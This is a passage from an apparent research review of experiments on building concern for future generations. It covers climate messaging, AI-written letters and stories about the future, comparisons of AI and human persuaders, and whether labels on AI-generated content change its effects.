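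In the research on how many generations count, a similar exercise apparently extended concern from 250 years to 1,000, although the underlying scores rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Average concern declines slowly over the later generations, so a modest rise moves the point where it crosses a cut-off by centuries.

How much people will do for the future also depends on how likely they think they are to succeed. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, asked 246 Americans to choose between saving one person now for certain and saving ten future people with a probability that varied from 0 to 100 per cent. Someone who counted every life equally would switch to the ten once the probability passed 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of saving ten people saves one life on average. Participants required a higher probability the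 further in the future the ten people lived. Later experiments in the series suggested that feeling certain raises concern for the future, rather than the reverse.

So a scenario might increase concern partly by making the future feel more certain than it is. But the certainty in that choice was about whether help would work. A frightening letter mostly makes the harm feel certain, so it could make people surer that disaster is coming without making them more confident that they can prevent it.

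### The 63-country study

The largest test of such exercises, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), covered 59,440 people in 63 countries. It compared 11 short interventions with a control group that read a literary passage. The 60-country study of the political divide used data from the same project, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

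| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Pages of number-screening completed to plant trees (0–8) | None | No improvement |

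The first two effects are real but small, perhaps partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Making climate change feel closer increased belief even among people who started below 35.

Four interventions appeared to reduce the number of trees that people earned. Three of them, including the letter to a future person, were the most effective for the other outcomes, and the fourth was an appeal to work together. These four also took the longest, so participants may have had less patience left for a tedious task. This is a simpler explanation than that moving people emotionally gives them an excuse not to act. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions seemed to increase planting. A fairer test would use an action that takes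 no time, such as a donation.

### Fear and hope

Fear is, on average, a reasonably effective way to persuade people. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues of 127 papers, mostly about health, found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 SD. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do and assured them that they could do it. This fits Kim Witte's 1992 theory that people who feel threatened try to deal with the danger if they see an effective response, and otherwise try to deal with their fear, for instance by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

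Climate change is harder than a vaccination campaign in this respect, since no one person can remove the danger. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest comparison of fear and hope. Some of its 7,624 American participants imagined a bad future that could follow from inaction, and others imagined a good future that could follow from action. The main character was either the participant or a fictional person. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any of the other 16 interventions, and it increased anger, fear and the sense of risk. Imagining a fictional person in the bad future also raised intentions, but neither version of the good future clearly did.

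This is some evidence for using fear, but the result concerns intentions rather than actions. People could also still prevent the bad future, so the exercise didn't rely on fear alone. The exercise did not increase people's belief that the actions would make a difference.

Writing a letter to a child did almost as well and had broader effects. Participants wrote to a child they were close to, as if the child would read the letter as an adult, and described their hopes and efforts for a habitable planet. This increased anger, hope and determination, as well as intentions, confidence that actions would help, and willingness to share news and petitions. Neither exercise made climate change feel closer, which does not fit well with the theory that distance is the main obstacle. The similar letter in the 63-country study reduced tree planting, so the improvement in intentions may not extend to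 effort.

Frightening material can also lead to disbelief. In small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011, people who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after a message that ended in catastrophe, but not after one that ended with possible solutions. Other people may become resigned, accepting the threat but seeing no point in acting. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found in 2009 that the images that made climate change seem most important to British participants also tended to make them feel least able to do anything about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general tendency for fear to backfire, so disbelief and resignation are probably exceptions. They are most likely when the scenario offers no way out or the audience has a reason to reject it.

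### How long the effects last

Nobody has shown that these exercises have lasting effects on concern for future people. In the experiments on empathy, moral concern and climate action, participants answered the questions or did the task in the same session, usually within minutes. Law and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the wider concern persists. The cable television experiment did record a later decision, but it was about a purchase. The effects of a single reading or writing exercise may also differ from those of repeated exposure, which could strengthen concern or weaken it. A follow-up survey some weeks later would be cheap and would help distinguish a change of mind from an answer people give because what they just read suggested what the researchers want to hear.

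## Experiments with AI-written personal futures

In the exercises described so far, people did most of the imagining themselves. Generative AI can do much of it for them, and researchers tested whether this changes people's views in two studies from 2026. In March, Powdthavee and colleagues published their trial of the letters from 2050, which parents simply read. In October, Ashkinaze and colleagues published two experiments with the As-If Machine, which helps people write a story about their own lives.

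### The letters from 2050

Powdthavee and colleagues recruited 3,000 American parents with a child aged 15 or under for a study called "Perspectives on Future Scenarios", a title that did not mention climate change. They randomly assigned each parent to read a bulleted status report, a letter from a stranger in 2050, or a letter from the parent's own child. In every format, parents could open two futures, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Parents then rated their support for the package, which included higher income tax and lower military spending. Finally, they chose whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

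The stranger's letter increased empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points and the child's letter by 0.54, or roughly 0.4 SD. The letters did not increase support for the package. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 5.78 after both the report and the stranger's letter, and 5.73 after the child's. The confidence intervals for the differences from the report ran from −0.20 to 0.18 points for the stranger's letter and from −0.25 to 0.14 for the child's, which makes a gain of more than about 0.11 SD unlikely. However, every group read about both futures, so the trial can't show whether reading about them in any format changes minds. Support was also high to begin with, which left limited room to rise.

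The effect on donations is much less certain. After the report, 46.4 per cent of parents gave away their bonus, compared with 50.0 per cent after the stranger's letter and 50.6 per cent after the child's. The intervals for the letters run from about 2 percentage points below the report's rate to 9 or 10 points above it, so they include both no effect and an effect large enough to be useful to charities. The researchers chose the sample size expecting about a fifth of parents to donate. Nearly half did, which made a difference of a few points harder to detect.

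A letter from a parent's own child did no better than a letter from a stranger on either outcome. This is weak evidence about personalisation in general, because the two letters were nearly identical. Parents rated the realism of the child's letter at 4.55 out of 7, only slightly above the midpoint.

### Who finished reading

Of the 3,000 parents, 2,422 passed the attention and data quality checks, but the main analysis covers only the 1,654 who opened both futures. These were 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the 2,422 were split evenly, with about 807 in each group, then about 82 per cent of the report group opened both futures, compared with 64 per cent of the stranger group and 59 per cent of the child group. The letters given to the stranger and child groups were several times as long as the reports, which probably explains much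 of the difference.

Powdthavee and colleagues announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to make the results look better. But it partly undoes the random assignment, because parents who will read two long letters may differ from parents who will read two short lists. The remaining groups were similar in politics, income and education, but the researchers did not measure beforehand how much parents cared about the climate or how patient they were.

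If the child's letter had no effect on empathy, and the whole gap came from parents who would have finished the report but not the letter, a rough calculation puts those parents' average empathy at about 3.9, compared with 5.8 for the rest. A difference that large seems unlikely, so the letters probably did increase empathy, although perhaps by less than the published figures.

Dropout is a less plausible explanation for the lack of an effect on policy support. If the parents who gave up on the letters were mainly those with little interest in the climate, their absence should have made the letters look more effective. But committed supporters may have dropped out instead because they felt they had nothing to learn. Analysing all 2,422 parents in their original groups, including those who read only one letter or none, would be a better test.

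### Why empathy did not become support

Parents who scored one point higher on empathy supported the package by about 0.52 points more. If empathy caused that difference, the stranger's letter should have increased support by about a third of a point, but it clearly didn't. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that empathy may have raised support while something else lowered it. A simpler explanation is that people who feel strongly for future generations tend to differ in other ways, such as their politics, which a letter does not change.

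Disbelief is one possible explanation. Parents who read the letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.62) and 0.30 for the child's (0.09 to 0.51). The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the bad future was. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

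One proposed explanation is that showing two contrasting futures in one message may make the good one seem less achievable. But the report also showed both futures, so the contrast can't be the whole explanation. The letters also described how the results came about, while the report only listed them. In Pat's good future, for example, governments around the world came together at the end of 2030 and cut military spending to pay for forests. Professional forecasters found a diplomatic break more believable when it came with a cause, but a cause that readers find hard to believe may make an outcome less believable.

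Even so, disbelief would explain only a little. A one-point rise in the perceived likelihood of the good future went with 0.25 points more support, so a drop of 0.42 would lower support by about a tenth of a point. The letters changed people's sympathy, but not most of the other things that vividness was expected to change. They did not affect motivation to act or fear, the two emotions most closely tied to support, and they did not make climate change feel closer or the lives of people in 2050 easier to picture.

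### How the As-If Machine works

The As-If Machine uses four agents, which are language models with separate instructions. In the satellite experiment, participants first stated where they lived, which service they relied on most, how much cash they had at home and whom they would most want to reach in an emergency. The Initializer used these answers to write an opening in which an ordinary day goes wrong. The Predictor then listed how the event would affect that person, and the Storyteller turned the opening and effects into a plot.

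Participants saw only the opening. As they continued the story, the fourth agent, the Autocompleter, offered suggestions based on the hidden plot. Participants could press Tab to accept a suggestion, or ignore it. Over the two experiments, they accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about one in six.

Early testers objected when the Autocompleter completed a phrase such as "I was..." with a feeling they didn't have, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed it to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer. In the finished stories, the Autocompleter's words mostly described settings and events, while participants supplied words such as "worried", "feel" and "panic".

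### Science funding and satellites

The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 participants. Those who used the As-If Machine spent six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a specialist, caused by cuts to the grants that train doctors. One control group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy, and the other wrote about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

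The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants. This time, participants using the machine wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites, which stopped card payments, navigation and phone service. The expert-written story came from a NATO workshop and described how a similar attack would disrupt daily life. The unrelated writing task was the same as in the first experiment.

The table puts these results beside those of the letters, with the letters' effects converted to standard deviations.

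| Material and comparison | Change in feeling (SD) | Change in policy views (SD, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's letter, against the report | Empathy +0.44 | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.11) |
| Child's letter, against the report | Empathy +0.38 | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Science funding, against the expert story | Closeness +0.36 | +0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | Closeness +0.80 | +0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
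| Satellites, against the expert story | Closeness +0.38 | +0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Satellites, against unrelated writing | Closeness +0.90 | +0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

For a seven-minute exercise, the machine had a large effect on participants' views of satellite policy. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83 after using the machine, 72 after reading the expert story and 69 after unrelated writing. Those who used the machine also said they would be more likely to vote against a candidate who cut funding for satellite security, although nobody measured how they actually voted.

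The gains in closeness should be discounted somewhat, because participants in the science experiment were asked whether they could clearly imagine how funding cuts could affect them personally, and those who used the AI had just spent six minutes imagining that. The comparison story, about a girl, described a success of science rather than a cut. The NATO story was a fairer comparison, and the gain over it was about the same.

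### Why one topic moved and the other did not

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose mainly because people had more settled opinions on science funding than on satellite security. American news outlets had run about 30 times as many stories on science funding in the previous two years. In the control groups, ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in views on science funding and 0.7 per cent on satellite security. Participants were about twice as likely to mention an existing opinion when commenting on the science material as on the satellite material. Within the science experiment, people who knew little about the topic moved by 0.32 SD relative to the expert story, while those who knew more did not move.

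The researchers also tested five other explanations:

- The software had improved between the experiments, but people who did the unrelated writing task did not rate the newer version higher.
- The participants differed, but adjusting for 13 characteristics left the gap as large as before.
- The satellite stories might have been closer in wording to the attitude questions, but the science stories were in fact closer to theirs.
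- Views on science might have had no room to rise, but a model that allows for this gave nearly the same result.
- The story about the girl was more moving than the NATO story. This could explain about a fifth of the difference between the two comparisons with expert stories, but none of the larger difference between the comparisons with unrelated writing.

Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test whether the attitude questions themselves were responsible, which seems to me the most serious gap. The science experiment had only two questions. One was how much American science had benefited people like the participant over the past decade, and a story about a future wait for a doctor gives little reason to change that answer. The other was what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Group averages on this second question were between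 17 and 19 per cent, but individual answers varied so widely that a real shift would be hard to see. The satellite experiment had seven questions, which dealt directly with importance, spending and voting. They changed the questions because they couldn't tell whether the machine had failed to change views on science or had changed something they had not measured. Asking the same kind of questions on both topics would help to settle this.

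Neither experiment shows which feature of the system matters. For the satellite story, the agents were instructed to end with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot". Users may have changed their views because the story was personal, because they wrote it, or because it was bleak.

### Reading a letter and writing a story

There is little evidence that people resist a letter they are given but persuade themselves when they write. Among people who wrote with the software, policy views were unrelated to how much control they felt they had over the story or how much AI text they accepted. These are only correlations, and everyone in the group wrote something. A proper test would have one group read a finished story and another write one with the software, which neither team did.

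The choice of topic may explain more. Climate policy resembles science funding more than satellite security, because most people have heard the arguments and many have taken a side. For science funding, the As-If Machine's effects on policy views were 0.16 and 0.10 SD, not far from the upper limit for the letters. The two trials' results therefore differ much less than a comparison of the letters with the satellite study suggests. Parents were also judging a package that would raise their taxes, while the satellite questions mostly let people favour more protection without paying for it.

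### When detail invites doubt

A scenario needs detail to be vivid, but readers may disbelieve any of those details. The 14-month wait is the clearest example. Twenty-nine per cent of the substantive answers about what had worked cited specifics such as the wait, while 22 per cent of those about what hadn't worked called the wait unrealistic. Some people accepted that waits could be that long but not that funding cuts would cause them.

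In the satellite experiment, some people objected to the scale of the disaster, which one called "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Implausibility was the most common complaint, making up 29 of 78 substantive criticisms and coming from about one in ten of the machine's users. Yet policy views moved most in this experiment, so a scenario can strike some readers as far-fetched and still persuade people on average. With the letters, however, a good future that seems too neat may lower people's hopes of reaching it.

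Even when people write the story themselves, they can take the plot somewhere the fixed details no longer fit, as when a 14-month wait turns up in a story about suspected cancer. Two satellite participants also reported suggestions that included made-up facts about their lives, such as a call to an aunt who had died. Such errors were rare, but they would be much more serious in a charity appeal sent to a million people than in a study whose participants had agreed to take part.

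Others complained that the AI interrupted their train of thought or kept returning to the scenario. In the science experiment, about 13 per cent of the criticisms were that the personal story had crowded out funding policy. In the satellite experiment, 17 per cent of the criticisms were that the story showed the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent one. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the personal story has to stay believably connected to its political cause. That requires more explanation, which makes it read less like a story.

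### How the machine could be misused

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that their system could make invented risks feel personal. They still think it is less dangerous than material people only see, because participants write their own stories and decide whether to accept each suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario beforehand. But they point out that another operator could omit that notice and would control both the scenario and how hard the agents steer. They cite an earlier experiment in which an AI writing assistant with a hidden bias shifted people's opinions.

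Co-writing may protect participants less than it appears to. They could reject a phrase, but they could not see the plot behind it or the instruction to rule out a rescue. The system also never states its policy argument openly, which the researchers list among the features meant to stop people arguing back. People who draw the conclusion themselves may believe they reached it independently. The effects did not depend on people's attitudes towards AI, so disliking it did not protect them either.

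### Conversations with a future self

Other researchers have used AI to simulate people's older selves. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) had people aged 18 to 30 describe their lives and hopes and upload a photograph. Software aged the face, and a language model wrote the person's life story up to age 60 and then chatted as the person at that age. The final sample had 344 people, 73 of whom had the chat.

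The experiment measured future self-continuity, the sense of being connected to the person one will become. This sense rose by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale among people who chatted with the character, and by 0.22 among people who only answered the questions about their lives. About half of the gain may therefore come from thinking about one's life rather than from the chat. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points after the chat, but rose slightly in the group that neither chatted nor answered the questions. People did not become more inclined to consider the future consequences of their actions.

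The instructions described the future self as successful in the chosen career, so participants talked with a character whose hopes had largely come true. The conversation was therefore not a forecast. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that such characters could depict the future inaccurately in ways that harm present decisions, endorse bad behaviour, or encourage people to rely on them too much. Feeling closer to oneself at 60 is also different from moral concern, because the person who benefits is oneself.

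A follow-up suggests that realistic faces and voices may not be necessary to increase self-continuity. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, compared three formats with a neutral voice: a text chat, a copy of the participant's own voice, and a talking, aged face. All three increased self-continuity by 0.60 to 0.76 points more than the neutral voice did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With only 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39), whatever the format.

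The same idea had very little effect when applied to the climate. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) gave Americans a fixed text or a short chat, using one of several strategies, including asking them to picture their future selves. Among the 1,129 people analysed, beliefs and behaviour barely changed. A personalised chat about the future self slightly increased intentions to act (p = 0.04), but with so many outcomes and strategies tested, this result could easily be chance.

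Doudkin and colleagues also ran the experiment on language models playing people. With the future-self strategy, intentions rose by less than 1 per cent of the scale among real people, by about 10 per cent among simulations based on those people's profiles, and by 14 per cent among simulations of invented characters. A campaign that tested its scenarios only on AI would badly overestimate their effect.

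### Pictures of a changed climate

Image generators were depicting climate futures before language models could write convincing letters. *ClimateGAN* (2021) describes a model that adds a severe flood to a photograph of a real street to make climate change feel less distant. The picture looks equally convincing whether or not the street is likely to flood, so viewers need a separate estimate of the risk.

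*CLAImate* (2025) describes a prototype that adapts its explanations and charts to a user's location and knowledge. Seven of ten British participants said that it improved their understanding and made the risks more relevant to where they live. A study of ten people with no control group can't show that the prototype works. Accuracy is a larger worry, because local detail is of little use if the claims lack support. The system scored 70 per cent on FactScore, which measures the share of individual claims that a reliable source supports.

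### What happens later

The letters trial, the As-If Machine experiments and the studies of AI-generated future selves each measured outcomes in the same session as the intervention. The nearest evidence on later behaviour comes from older work with aged photographs and avatars, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues review. Bank customers who saw an aged picture of themselves were 16 per cent more likely to pay into a retirement account. In another study, convicted offenders who talked with an older version of themselves in virtual reality reported less drinking and overspending a week later. These changes benefit the person who makes them and may be easier to bring about than sacrifices for strangers. The longest follow-up in the review is a three-month pilot of a smartphone app for first-year students. The students' commitment to their goals fell at first, and three months later there were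 only trends towards thinking more about the future and feeling more capable.

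## Experiments on AI-written appeals, synthetic images and labels

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared their machine's stories with stories by experts, but those experts weren't trying to beat it. In other recent experiments, AI and people compete to persuade the same audience. These experiments mostly concern current policies and existing charities, so they offer only indirect evidence about future scenarios. But many are larger than the trials of AI-written futures, and some measure behavior.

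### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

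| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI still led by 4.1 points when the debaters returned after eight hours of studying how it would have replied in their place. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

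The last experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants would donate. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI relied mostly on facts about what a donation achieves, yet participants rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. All the conversations were in text, and canvassers might do better in person.

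When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Short appeals and who tells the story

An AI can answer objections as they come up in a chat, but not in a fixed text such as a letter from 2050. Its advantage over people is much smaller in short written appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six social media posts for cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, without saying which were which. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 participants,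 the human writers were students with training in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2 per cent of the bonus and the average human post 12.7 per cent. In the second, with 642 participants, the human writers were members of the public who could win $10 for a successful post, and the figures were 13.3 and 10.5 per cent.

These differences are fractions of a cent. Every participant saw both kinds of post, so the experiments show how people split their money between appeals, not whether AI appeals increase the total they give.

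Caffier and colleagues also tailored some posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and tailored others to the wrong kind of reader. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, while generic and wrongly tailored posts each received about 11 per cent. Tailoring may therefore help a little, but a charity with poor data could lose the benefit or do worse than with a generic appeal.

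The narrator may matter more. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments by the psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues, who varied whether an appeal came from a human or an AI fundraiser and whether it was in the first person ("I lost my home") or the third. In the first study, 345 people read about a fictional girl with a serious illness and could give her up to 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money. The AI fundraiser raised 69.8 tokens in the first person and 44.8 in the third. The human fundraiser raised 50.2 in the first person and 74.7 in the third.

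Participants knew when an appeal came from AI, so the result is some evidence that a synthetic person can move donors without deceiving them. Talhelm had expected the opposite. The researchers found that the effect came from sympathy rather than credibility, and that it disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group. Talhelm suggests that the first-person AI has the pull of a single victim but doesn't arouse the suspicion people feel towards a human who asks for money.

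Larger tests have mostly failed to find that pull, which weakens the explanation. The result is also so large and unexpected that it needs independent replication. Judging by the published standard errors, a gap of 25 tokens is about one standard deviation, more than ten times the average effect of fundraising techniques.

### Changing minds and prompting action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether an AI that changes people's opinions also gets them to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the AI tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations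 increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence in the first experiment.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but other results also suggest that different things influence opinions and actions. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at winning signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and signatures came mainly from people who had.

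So a study that measures only attitudes may miss an effect on people who already agree but have not acted. The letters from 2050 might have had such an effect, but the donation result was too uncertain to tell.

In text, AI is at least as persuasive as skilled people on political questions. It is less clear whether AI also changes moral concern. Signing a petition for animals or giving to sick children may reflect such concern, but none of these experiments measured it directly.

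### Facts, stories and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of why AI persuades. It tested 19 language models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models information about the participant, told each model to follow one of eight strategies, and trained some models specifically to persuade.

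Personal information added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of using it added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less effective than facts. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences both did worse than the general instruction to be persuasive.

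Training also mattered more than personal information. Using a model trained to predict persuasion to choose replies made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the researchers would expect from building a model with a hundred times the computing power.

The successful methods all used many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing the AI also shortened its messages and gave participants more time to think of objections, so these results don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people.

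The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make false claims about 30 per cent of the time, nearly twice the average. But the false claims don't seem to be the reason for the greater persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models instructed to produce many facts may include false ones because they run out of good ones.

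Audiences are unlikely to catch the errors. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

These results suggest that emotion alone may do little to change policy views. A letter from 2050 contains few facts about how a policy works, and the reader can't question it. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The lack of facts and the lack of conversation may help to explain why the letters raised empathy but not support. The results are less relevant to the As-If Machine, because tailoring an argument to someone's age or party is different from setting a story in that person's life.

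The results are more promising for getting people to act. In the petition experiments, eight strategies, including an emotional one, each increased signing by 16 to 24 percentage points. The most effective one let the AI combine the others. Emotional scenarios may therefore be better suited to getting sympathisers to act than to converting opponents. Adding facts could help with opponents, but someone would have to check them. Fact-checkers can verify a claim about this year's emissions, but for a claim about 2050 they can check only the evidence and assumptions behind it.

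### Labels on arguments

A disclosure label could affect whether people believe the content is real, whether they trust its sender, or whether the content changes their attitudes. Much of the disagreement over whether labels "work" comes from treating these effects as one.

Labeling written arguments as AI-generated has had little effect on how much they change attitudes. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans the same AI-written policy messages with a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). However, the messages relied on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues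 expect that a label might have more effect on a personal, human-sounding appeal. A letter from one's child is closer to that kind of appeal than a policy message is.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was AI. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the notice added almost no new information.

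A third group saw the notice and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The fuller notice disclosed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid such notices unless the law requires them, since disclosing their purpose reduced both persuasion and goodwill.

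*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A notice saying only that the system was AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery reduced trust in the system by 0.1 to 0.2 SD but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

### Labels on charity and climate images

Labels seem to matter more for pictures, perhaps because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 SD. In the second, a label with an added warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 SD. The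 plain AI label did not make people noticeably less willing to share the posts.

Labelling an image as AI-generated can make a charity advertisement less credible. Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, showed 226 Americans an appeal with an AI-generated picture of a person in need. Those who saw an AI label rated the appeal's credibility at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 4.19 among those who saw no label. Public complaints about charities that use such images are consistent with this result.

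Their evidence on donations is much weaker. In another experiment, 180 people saw a wildlife appeal and said how much of a possible $2 bonus they would give. They offered an average of $1.20 when the label credited AI and $1.61 when it credited a professional wildlife photographer. This difference may be because the photographer's credit raised donations, not because the AI label lowered them. At least one of the reported details must also be wrong, because the published standard deviations are $1.32 and $1.35, and the standard deviation of amounts between $0 and $2 can't be much above $1.

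*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) comes closest to testing labels on a future scenario. In its first two experiments, with 1,086 Americans in total, realistic AI images of flooded or burning cities increased fear, sadness and guilt. They also made people feel pressured, which was associated with anger and counterarguing. The images did not significantly increase willingness to make sacrifices, such as paying more for petrol, compared with a message without a picture.

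The third experiment, with 1,494 people, added a label to some of the images. People who saw the label felt as much fear and sadness as people who took the image for a photograph. A laboratory study, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), is consistent with this. In that study, labels affected how people processed a face, but not the brain response that the researchers used as a sign of emotional processing.

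The label lowered trust in the sender, and so did suspicion that the image was AI-generated. Willingness to make sacrifices averaged 4.8 out of 7 without an image and 4.6 with a labelled image, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who saw the image without a label, willingness averaged 4.9 for those who thought it was a photograph and 4.3 for those who suspected AI or were unsure.

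Bünzli and Eppler conclude that undisclosed AI images can backfire, but the fairer reading is that the images brought no benefit with or without a label. The researchers did not randomly assign people to be suspicious, and people who distrust climate campaigns may also be quicker to suspect a fake. If about 500 people saw the unlabelled image, their overall average was about 4.5, almost the same as with the label.

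All of these images showed disasters. Pictures of a future people would like may be more effective. Bünzli and Eppler cite a 2024 study in which AI-generated pictures of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies.

### Labelled video

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. In the main comparison, Americans watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe, then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that this particular video was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), and −0.29 in a control group that could not hear the confession. The warning therefore removed more than 60 per cent of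 the video's influence. Even people who said they believed the warning often relied on what they had seen.

Each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people. Participants also knew little else about the official and may have treated the confession as part of the researchers' story, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule out. But other studies had similar results. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a video in which a fake witness accuses someone of a crime, and found that giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

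An AI label is more useful on a deepfake than on a future scenario. A deepfake falsely shows an event as having happened, so a label that viewers believe should remove its value as evidence. Viewers already know that a film set in 2050 is not a recording. They most need to know how likely its events are and what its makers want, and an AI label covers neither. The label is more useful for a synthetic victim in a present-day appeal, because donors might otherwise think the person is real.

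### False memories

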